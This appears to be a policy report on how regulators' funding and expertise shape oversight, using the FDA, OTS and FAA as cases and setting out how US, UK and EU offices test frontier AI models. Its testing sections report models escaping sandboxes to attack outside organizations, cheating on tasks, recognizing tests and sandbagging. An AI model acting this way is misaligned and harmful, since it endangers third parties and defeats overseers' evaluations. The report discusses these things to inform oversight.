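### The staff cuts of 2025

In April 2025, the FDA cut about 3,500 positions in layoffs that affected more than one in six employees. Those who left included senior decision-makers in drug safety and approval, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, a medical article on heart damage from drugs. The division that answered safety questions from health professionals and the public lost 75% to 90% of its staff.

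The FDA's accounts show no collapse in the staff time spent on drug review:

| Staff-years on drug review | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Center for drugs | 3,528 | 3,487 |
| Center for biological products, such as vaccines | 999 | 1,095 |
| Inspections office | 169 | 139 |
| Headquarters | 288 | 411 |
| Center for devices | 17 | 21 |
| Total | 5,001 | 5,153 |

This count offers limited reassurance because the fiscal year includes six months from before the layoffs. The count also treats approved leave as time worked, so it may include people who had already stopped working, and it doesn't measure how much experience the agency lost. The 18% drop in inspection time is a more specific reason for concern, since inspectors check drug factories.

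The FDA had enough fee money. It spent $17 million less in fees than the year before, and its unspent balance grew by $117 million to $414 million. By the end of September, the center for drugs had filled only one of the four reviewer posts it had created to handle a growing workload. As at the NRC, the administration could cut staff even when fees were available to pay them.

The FDA was on course to meet eight of its ten review goals for submissions received in fiscal 2025, down from all ten the year before. These results are preliminary and don't show that the layoffs caused the decline. If the agency has fewer experienced reviewers but the same deadlines, the studies of rushed approvals suggest that the harm may appear in later safety warnings as well as in missed deadlines.

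### AI Now on copying the FDA's funding

The AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of large technology companies, has examined what FDA-style regulation would mean for AI. It attributes the FDA's strength to its power to keep products off the market, but treats the agency's funding as a warning. It concludes that a regulator dependent on industry money can become "beholden to industry motives" without intending to, and criticizes the FDA for meeting much more often with industry than with the public.

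AI Now's account of the fees is partly inaccurate. It describes reviewers paid from a particular applicant's fees, and says that the applicant then gets reports on how the agency used the money. The FDA pools the fees and reports on the program to Congress. AI Now also cites an estimate that fees fund 65% of the FDA's work. The share was 77% for drug review but well below 65% for the whole agency, which in 2025 received $3.5 billion in tax money, $1.5 billion in prescription drug fees, and smaller amounts from other industries.

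AI Now's criticism of the negotiations is more convincing, and the 2026 talks support it. AI Now wants designers of an AI regulator to assume that the industry will eventually gain influence, and to make sure from the start that companies can't set the agenda. It acknowledges that restricting moves between the agency and the industry can make it hard to hire good people in a fast-changing field, so a ban on such moves would not be a simple solution.

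AI Now also identifies a form of dependence that drug reviewers don't have. Testing AI systems will probably require a lot of cloud computing, and the main American suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so even a fully tax-funded agency might have to rent computers from companies whose AI products it regulates.

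## Bank supervision and aircraft certification: dependence on fees and on company engineers

A drug company that dislikes its FDA reviewers can't switch to another American agency, and no single company pays a large share of the FDA's fees. By contrast, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised savings banks from 1989 to 2011, got up to 15% of its fee income from one bank, and any bank could leave for another regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't charge manufacturers for reviewing aircraft designs, but it relies on the manufacturers' own engineers for much of the checking.

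Examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) described dangerous lending at Washington Mutual year after year, but their managers did not force the bank to stop. At the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the officials who decided what pilots needed to learn about the Boeing 737 MAX did not know how its flight-control software worked. Comparing these failures helps separate the effect of a regulator's funding from the effect of its expertise.

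### How savings banks paid their supervisor

Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s to charter and supervise thrifts, which are savings banks that must keep most of their assets in mortgage lending. OTS was part of the Treasury and oversaw about 765 thrifts in 2009, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Thrifts funded the agency through fees assessed twice a year.

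OTS used to base its charges on assets alone. It then found that they could follow its costs more closely, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (1998) adopted a formula with three parts:

assessment = size component + condition component + complexity component

size component = base amount + marginal rate × (assets − floor of the band)

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Who must pay assessments and fees?* (2016) divides thrifts into seven bands by assets, from those with up to $67 million to those with more than $35 billion. Larger thrifts paid lower rates because a thrift ten times larger does not take ten times as much work to supervise.

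The condition component depended on the examiners' own rating of the thrift. American bank supervisors give each bank an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5, called CAMELS after the factors it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *How does OTS determine my condition component?*, a thrift rated 1 or 2 paid nothing extra. A thrift rated 3 paid an extra 50 percent of its size component, and one rated 4 or 5 paid an extra 100 percent.

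On paper, then, OTS earned more by being strict. Washington Mutual paid at least $30 million a year while it held a rating of 2. If nearly all of that came from size-based fees, a downgrade to 3 would have brought in about $15 million more. But OTS would have collected the extra money only if the bank stayed under its supervision, and a higher bill gave the bank another reason to contest the rating or leave.

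Washington Mutual also paid OTS far more in fees than its supervision cost. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) reports that the bank had over $300 billion in assets and supplied 12% to 15% of OTS's assessment revenue from 2003 to 2008. OTS staff spent about 31,000 hours on each of the bank's last two examinations, which is a year's work for about 21 people at the NRC's allowance of roughly 1,500 productive hours per person. Managers and headquarters staff would add to the cost, but losing the bank would still have reduced OTS's income by much more than its workload.

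### What the examiners found

OTS did not lack examiners at Washington Mutual, and they did not miss the main problem. They gave the bank 545 separate findings on its safety and soundness:

| Examination | Staff hours | Findings | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 17,825 | 148 | 2 |
| 2004 | 22,838 | 116 | 2 |
| 2005 | 29,545 | 64 | 2 |
| 2006 | 30,784 | 45 | 2 |
| 2007 | 31,521 | 68 | 2 |
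| 2008 | 31,273 | 104 | 3, then 4 |

Most of the important findings concerned underwriting, the checks a lender makes on whether a borrower can repay. In 2003, 2004 and 2005, examiners called the bank's underwriting of home loans less than satisfactory. In 2007, they noted that it had 14 employees to oversee more than 34,000 outside mortgage brokers. By the end of that year, the bank had not verified the borrower's income for half of its subprime loans and 73% of its "option ARMs", adjustable-rate mortgages that let people pay so little each month that their debt could grow. The bank made almost $618 billion in home loans from 2005 to 2007, while OTS repeated its criticism.

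The examiners' knowledge did have gaps. In 2005, the bank's own investigators found fraudulent information in 83% of the loans they reviewed from one California office and 58% of those from another. Nobody told OTS, which learned of it only after ordering a new investigation two years later. OTS also let the bank keep the main record of which findings it had fixed, an arrangement the agency allowed at no other thrift. When the inspectors general asked about 39 serious findings that still looked open, OTS needed considerable time and effort to establish what had happened to them.

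### Why OTS did not act

The Office of Thrift Supervision could order changes, and its policy called for formal action when a thrift repeatedly broke promises to fix problems. It issued Washington Mutual an order about money-laundering controls in 2007 but never took formal action over the safety of the bank's lending. Examiners told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the agency had not discussed enforcement internally until 2008.

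After losses forced a downgrade in February 2008, OTS asked the bank's board for a resolution promising improvements. An official at the bank wrote it, and the regional director accepted it even though two OTS managers objected that it required no specific corrections. OTS then prepared a stronger agreement, a memorandum of understanding, but dropped a planned outside review of the board's oversight at the bank's request. One email in the hearing exhibits of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2010) called the agreement "another example of a benign supervisory document". OTS signed it on September 7, 2008. Depositors began withdrawing money heavily the following week, and OTS closed the bank on September 25, in the largest bank failure in American history.

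Senior officials also overruled staff who wanted to be tougher. In May 2007, an OTS official in Washington pointed out that the agency's policy treated loans without documents as unsafe. The regional director warned a colleague not to pass this view on as OTS policy. Another examiner declined to push for a lower rating on the bank's compliance with consumer law because the agency had no firm standards to cite.

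Deference is part of the explanation. The head of OTS, John Reich, called Washington Mutual "my largest constituent" in an email. He said he used the word out of habit from his years working in Congress. In 2008 he apologized to the bank's chief executive for how he was delivering news of the stronger agreement. The bank also asked for leniency and sometimes got it, as when it persuaded OTS to reduce a "criticism" of its underwriting to a "recommendation".

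The bank's profits mattered at least as much. Examiners told the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General that they found it hard to lower the bank's rating while it was making money and borrowers were paying. The OTS handbook warned against this reasoning.

The evidence that fees influenced supervision is weaker than some accounts suggest. The Senate subcommittee wrote only that it was "possible" that the bank's importance to the budget of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), and the fear that it would switch regulators, had tempered supervision. It relied on the size of the bank's payments and on a former risk officer at the bank, who wondered whether OTS could have survived the bank's failure. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) nevertheless presents the inquiry's findings as a case of regulatory capture. By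 Carpenter and Moss's standard, the findings show a clear motive but don't prove that it changed decisions.

Two comparisons also suggest that fees alone were not to blame. The OCC, which supervises national banks, is also funded by assessments, yet two former Washington Mutual risk officers who had dealt with both agencies said OTS was much gentler. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, collects insurance premiums and could not lose Washington Mutual to a rival supervisor. Yet it too left the bank's rating unchallenged until 2008, because the risks had not yet turned into losses. After 17 reviews of failed institutions, the Treasury's inspector general testified that lax enforcement was "not unique to OTS".

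The FDIC took a harsher view of Washington Mutual sooner than OTS did. It had estimated that liquidating the bank would cost $41.5 billion, nearly the whole insurance fund, and it pressed for a rating of 4 while OTS resisted. But under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that a bank was very risky before OTS would let it examine the files it needed to judge the risk. In 2007, OTS refused its request to check loan files against new mortgage guidelines. A second regulator with its own money at stake is a useful safeguard, but it needs a right of access that the first can't block.

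### Switching to another regulator

OTS gained another very large fee payer in March 2007. Countrywide, one of the biggest American mortgage lenders, gave up its national bank charter and became a thrift, so OTS replaced the OCC as its supervisor. The trade publication Inside Mortgage Finance reported that the company cited less oversight and a friendlier regulator in OTS. Countrywide publicly attributed the move to several months of strategic analysis. It spent about 18 months under OTS before its losses forced a sale to Bank of America.

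The OCC had never brought a public enforcement action against Countrywide either, so the company was not leaving to escape a well-documented crackdown. But losing even a few banks can teach a regulator that strictness might cost it fees. *Neglect and Inaction*, a report by the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group that wanted a new consumer agency, argues that both OTS and the OCC avoided actions that might have led banks to switch charters. A state charter was also a cheaper option, because a state-chartered bank pays its state for supervision but pays nothing for supervision by the FDIC or the Federal Reserve.

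Seru's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* describes a study of state-chartered banks, which federal and state supervisors take turns examining on a schedule fixed by law. Because both examine the same bank under the same rules, differences in their ratings mostly reflect the supervisors. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. This fits the idea that fees make supervisors lenient, but states also have local economies to protect, and the study did not test the effect of fees.

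Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, looked to banking for evidence on how funding affects regulators' incentives. It is hard to test whether higher fees lead to leniency, because big banks pay higher fees and also differ from small ones in many other ways. Fee schedules with bands, like the one at OTS, help because the rate changes abruptly at a set asset size, while the banks just above and below it are otherwise much alike. Comparing these banks can show how fees affect the treatment of ordinary banks near a threshold, but not how officials treat a bank that pays an eighth of their budget, where the temptation to be lenient is presumably stronger.

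Congress abolished OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The OCC's *Integration of National Bank and Federal Savings Association Regulations* explains that the OCC took over rule-making for all thrifts, and the FDIC took over OTS's other work on state-chartered thrifts. The reform left banks with one fewer regulator to choose from but did not end fee funding, since the OCC still depends on assessments.

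An AI agency funded by equal fees from five developers would depend more on each of them than OTS did on Washington Mutual. But if the developers had no other agency to apply to, they would have less power over it than the bank had over OTS. They could regain some of that power if a state or foreign license let them sell the same models to the same customers.

### How the FAA uses company engineers

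Congress appropriates the FAA's money each year, mostly from taxes on airline tickets, freight and fuel, and from general taxation. Boeing can't reduce a reviewer's budget by taking its aircraft elsewhere, and no other American agency certifies aircraft designs.

Before the FAA certifies a new aircraft design, the agency and the manufacturer agree on plans that list the safety requirements and how the company will show that the design meets each one. The FAA then decides which findings of compliance to make itself and which to delegate. For a delegated finding, an employee of the manufacturer examines the test results or analysis and approves them on the FAA's behalf. The FAA still issues the final certificate.

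Delegation is nearly as old as aircraft regulation, and Congress wrote it into the law that created the FAA in 1958. For decades the agency appointed individual company engineers to act for it, and they dealt directly with their FAA counterparts. In 2005, it created Organization Designation Authorization, under which a company runs a unit of employees who act for the agency. Companies chose the members of these units themselves until a later reform. Manufacturers wanted faster decisions, and the FAA wanted to save its specialists for new or risky features. Congress pushed for more delegation in 2012 and 2018. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees could act for the FAA, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

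### How the FAA lost track of the 737 MAX software

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move part of the tail to push the nose down. As first designed, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed maneuvers. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. It relied on a single sensor at a time, so one false reading could trigger it repeatedly.

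Some of the FAA staff who worked on flight testing and airworthiness learned that MCAS now operated at low speed, but the separate group that decided how much training pilots needed did not. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked that group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it agreed because it still thought the software would almost never operate. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training because that would make the plane easier to sell.

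Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported that Boeing had scattered the description of MCAS across many documents instead of presenting it as one complete function to be evaluated. The FAA had delegated much of the work and knew too little about the software to assess it independently. The panel thought FAA specialists would probably have asked for closer scrutiny if they had known the details. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who were acting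 for the FAA.

An agency that delegates the familiar parts of a design has to notice when one of them becomes unfamiliar, which is a harder problem than a shortage of experts. The FAA made its early decisions about MCAS when the software was weaker. Boeing knew about the later change before the FAA did, and nothing forced the agency to reconsider all of those decisions together.

The Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee reported on its 18-month investigation in September 2020. It found that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, a delay that Boeing classed as potentially catastrophic. Several of the company's authorized employees knew of the result, but the investigators found no sign that any told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorized employees who responded reported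 undue pressure.

The investigators also described two cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, one over protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the other over lightning protection on the 787. These disputes resemble the ones inside OTS, but Boeing paid the FAA no fees for certification, so an agency can become deferential to a company without depending on it for money.

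### Delegation after the crashes

The FAA defends delegation mainly by arguing that it has no realistic alternative. Its acting head told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary endorsed the system in January 2020, while recommending improvements. Even with more money, the FAA would struggle to hire people who know a new wing or engine as well as the engineers who designed it, and an AI agency would face the same difficulty.

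Aviation's record partly supports this defense. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American airliner killed dozens of people, although manufacturers' employees had approved much of the design work on the planes in service. But airlines, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to that record, and it excludes both 737 MAX crashes because foreign airlines operated those planes.

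Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve the individual members of a company's unit and assign its own advisers to them, and it forbids managers to interfere with the members' work. Companies must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command, and the FAA must examine certain critical features itself before it delegates them. The law also authorized money for more specialists. Delegating well takes expert staff too, because the agency has to understand a design before deciding which parts to delegate.

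An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganization of its unit had reduced interference, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members. In September 2025, the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing. The agency alleged, among other things, that an employee outside the unit had pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule, even though the member had already determined that the plane did not meet the standards.

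Later that month, the FAA partly restored a power it had taken from Boeing after the crashes. Boeing employees could again issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

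## Government offices that test frontier AI models

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each set up an office with its own staff to test frontier AI models, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing's engineers do much of its checking. Taxpayers fund all three offices, so no developer can cut their income by refusing to pay. But the American and British offices can test a model before its release only if the developer lets them, and all three compete for staff with companies that pay several times as much.

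The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK launched its AI Security Institute (AISI) the same year. The European Commission created the AI Office in 2024 to carry out the EU's AI Act, which sets rules for general-purpose models and extra duties for the most advanced ones.

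In September 2026, the Trump administration officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). CAISI's name has changed again too. NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the office did most of its 2026 work as CAISI.

### Budgets, staff and pay

| | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
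|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | Nearly $90 million a year, estimated from CAISI's budget | €46.5 million, as reported in 2025 |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | About 250 in 2025, with more than 100 technical staff by 2026 | More than 140, about half of them in the two enforcement units |
| Technical pay | Up to about $195,000 on the ordinary federal scale | Above usual civil service rates | $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, lightly taxed |
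| Can demand access to a model | No | No | Yes, since August 2, 2026 |
| Can keep a model off the market | No | No | Yes, since August 2, 2026 |

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $100 million because they measure different things. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, adds half of the loan to the appropriation to get about $15 million.

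The administration asked for $27 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027, and a House bill would provide $20 million a year. IFP thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million to do everything the administration assigned it in the AI Action Plan. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

IFP based its estimate on the staff each task would require, after talking to people at leading testing organizations. Those people may favor generous budgets, but the administration's own request is close to the $26 million that IFP estimates for a minimal version of the office. Only $11 million of the request is base funding. If Congress funded only that part, CAISI would have less money than in 2026 once the loan ends.

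AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If AISI still employs around 250 people, CAISI has fewer than about 85. In October 2026, the British government promised AISI another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Staff counts for the EU AI Office differ mainly because they cover different parts of it. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports an official reply from before August 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the safety and compliance units, the two that enforce the AI Act. The safety unit alone is smaller than the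 staff of 55 that inspected American select-agent laboratories in 2017.

Planned hiring is harder to determine. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026) describes about 40 contract posts to fill during 2027, if the budget allows. *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported an earlier plan for 53. These figures probably include some of the same posts.

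With 40 more people, the two enforcement units would have about 111. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that they need at least 200.

None of these offices can match what developers pay. Technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The top of the EU range is about an eighth of $1 million, before tax. The top salary at CAISI is about a fifth, based on IFP's figure of $195,200 for the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. IFP estimates that such an employee costs about $350,000 with benefits and overhead, so CAISI's entire 2026 budget would pay for about 43.

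Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that he wants talented people to come to CAISI for "tours of duty". This is a realistic way to recruit people who won't give up an industry salary permanently. But someone on a short tour will often expect to return to the industry, and Kwak described the prospect of industry jobs as a route to regulatory capture.

Hiring rules matter as well as pay. AISI can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles. The EU office hires only EU citizens, its hiring takes months, and its first contracts last one year. At least two of its staff left for AISI in 2025.

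### What each office can demand

CAISI and AISI work through voluntary agreements, which can give them very early access to models. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organizations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But neither office can fine a developer for refusing to take part or order it to delay a release.

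A company that dislikes an office's findings can share less with it next time, so control over access gives developers some of the influence that fees gave Washington Mutual over its supervisor. This is a risk to guard against rather than a documented case, and developers also benefit from having experts test their models at public expense.

The AI Office was in a similar position until August 2, 2026, when it gained three powers that Christoph (2026) describes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If those are not enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself. It can also order the developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and also apply to developers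 that refuse information or access.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produced) and everything the developer's own employees can see. In urgent cases, it can order a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the law. The AI Act still isn't a licensing law in the strict sense, since a developer doesn't need the office's permission to release a model.

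The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider whether they had a contract with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and this check may leave even fewer.

### Testing a model before release

Suppose a developer gives one of these offices a new model shortly before release, and the office wants to know whether the model could break into a company's network without human help.

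Before testing begins, the office's lawyers and security specialists agree on the terms of access, and its testers request the versions of the model they need. The customer version will usually refuse to carry out attacks, so the testers also need a version without those refusals to see what the model can do.

For this kind of test, the office can send instructions over the internet to a model running on the developer's computers. The office needs few computers of its own, but the developer controls how fast the model answers and may see what the testers ask. Under the EU regulation, the Commission can set a minimum speed and make the developer switch off logs that would record the testers' activity.

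Next, the office needs practice targets for the model to attack. People with experience of real break-ins design the tasks, and software engineers build a closed network of machines with realistic weaknesses. This takes ordinary servers and no access to the model, so the office can do it months ahead. The knowledge needed for tests on biological or chemical weapons is often elsewhere in government, and IFP expects CAISI to build those tests with agencies such as the Department of Energy.

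The testers then try to get the model's best performance. They connect it to scaffolding, software that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again after a mistake. Machine-learning engineers try different setups because the same model can fail a task with one and succeed with another.

Repeating each task many times uses most of the computing power, but IFP expects staff to cost far more than computing. It budgets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or less than $6 million of the $84 million. Giving a model only a few attempts at each task to save money can make it look weaker than it is.

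When a government office tests a model's hacking ability, security engineers have to keep the model inside the practice network. The model could get out and break into other organizations' systems, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did during tests in the summer of 2026.

After the runs, someone has to read what the model did. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a task properly, guessed until something worked, or failed because the task was faulty. A model may also cheat, for instance by finding the answer instead of carrying out the attack, and NIST's staff have written about cheating in tests of AI agents. Evaluators need to understand both hacking and language models, and they need access to the full reasoning, which a developer may not show to ordinary customers.

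The office also tests the version that customers will use. Specialists try to trick it into giving help it should refuse. They can do this with only the access a customer has, but they will find more weaknesses if the developer explains how its safeguards work.

Finally, the office has to decide what the results mean. A model that breaks into the practice network may add little to what skilled criminals can already do, or it may let a beginner do the same. Officials need to know which is true, and test scores alone don't show that.

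Testing from outside is less useful if the office also wants to know whether the model might deceive its users or resist control. Researchers may need to examine the model's internal workings, which usually requires the weights. If the office runs the model itself, it needs many specialized chips and strong security against theft.

The AI Office's call for applicants lists ten kinds of technology specialist for this work, including experts in AI safety, security, computing infrastructure and forecasting. The roughly 40 posts must also cover lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so the office may get only two or three specialists of each kind.

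### What a test can miss

A successful break-in proves that the model is capable of one, but a failed attempt proves much less, because another team with better scaffolding or more time might have succeeded.

Tests also become less useful as models improve, which testers call saturation. Once every new model passes a test, the results show only that each is at least that capable, not how much more dangerous the latest one is. IFP assumes that CAISI's tests, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates, which looks optimistic for tests of fast-improving skills. The AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A test that is hard only for the best models may therefore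 stop being useful within a year, so the office has to keep paying skilled people to write new ones.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested, for example because a practice network looks too tidy or a task resembles one from its training. If it then behaves more carefully, the office will think it safer than it is, and if it deliberately does badly at dangerous tasks, the office will underestimate what it can do. Testers can make their tasks more realistic and search the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but those signs may not appear there. Looking for them in the model's internal workings requires the deepest kind of access, which CAISI and AISI can get only if the developer agrees.

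Testing a finished model cannot reveal some facts that only the company knows. An office that tested only the finished versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would not have learned that some had escaped during internal tests. To learn such facts, a regulator needs incident reports, documents and interviews with staff, much as the FAA needed to know about Boeing's simulator tests.

### What the UK institute has found

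AISI has the strongest public record of the three. By 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, according to the annual report of DSIT, the science ministry that housed it. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, is widely used.

AISI's testing also finds specific faults. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some too and reported them privately, but outsiders have evidence only of AISI's usefulness to the developers.

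AISI can find faults in models but has no power to act on them. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained, according to Westminster Brief, that AISI's pre-release analysis of models did not stop Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualized images. This is a fair criticism of Britain's voluntary system but a weaker one of AISI's testers, who couldn't have blocked Grok whatever they found. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate amid growing calls for regulation. If AISI became a regulator, developers might be less willing to show it models early, unless the law required them to.

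AISI has more influence within government than CAISI. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. Computer Weekly reports that the government plans to move the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move would bring AISI's findings closer to the people who can act on them and make the institute easier for a prime minister to direct.

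### CAISI in the release decisions of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. CAISI was the obvious federal office to advise on it, but the White House removed CAISI's new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The next month, the Commerce Department took down a web page describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and did not explain why.

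On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. CAISI's official role covers unclassified tests. On June 12, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and Fable, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them from public use.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, appears to have tested the model only days before. Its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly told about the model's technical capabilities. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders with access to the president, in which the test results seem to have had little influence.

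Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and CAISI again played only a marginal role.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this a de facto licensing system. The label is reasonable because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, although no law required OpenAI to wait and the executive order said that nothing in it authorized mandatory licensing. An ordinary licensing agency would at least have published a standard and given reasons for its decision. The administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for such releases in early August but did not publish it.

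Administration officials also told CAISI to stop publishing the results of its tests on frontier models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in a June 26 letter from Senator Ted Budd (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible.

The halt was either incomplete or temporary. NIST has since posted CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, a week after the newspaper's report. CAISI had also published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which it found significant security weaknesses.

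These models were open-weight, so CAISI could download and test them without the developer's agreement. The public can't see what CAISI found about the American models whose release the government was deciding on, or whether officials followed its advice.

CAISI is small but has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Its problem in 2026 was a lack of authority rather than knowledge. As Transformer notes, no official or company has a legal duty to listen to its staff. A larger budget would let CAISI test more models, but it would not require anyone to act on the results.

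### The EU office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office has the legal authority that CAISI lacks, and began using it within about ten weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its own had attacked three organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to press reports described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

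Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the office sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The office asked about security, including whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of, about outside evaluations, and about how the companies monitor the use of their models. The European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on October 9 to discuss loss of control over models.

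On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The office had so far used only the mildest of its three powers in these cases, and had not found that either company broke the law.

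The companies' strongest defense may be that the AI Act exempts research. Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the office can examine a released model, including its weights, but has much less authority over the tests in which models escaped.

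## Levies on technology companies: New York's AI office and the EU's platform fee

Taxpayers fund all three government offices that test frontier models. From January 2027, New York will instead fund its AI office through a levy on the largest AI developers, which the office oversees. The state does not appear to have decided how to divide the cost among them. The European Union has charged the largest online platforms and search engines a levy for their supervision since 2023. It divides the cost using a detailed formula, which some payers have challenged in court every year.

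### New York's office for frontier AI

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

Under the act, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, pay the levy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* explains that affiliates' revenue counts too, so a small laboratory owned by a big technology company could qualify. A company that only uses or builds on another firm's model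 does not qualify.

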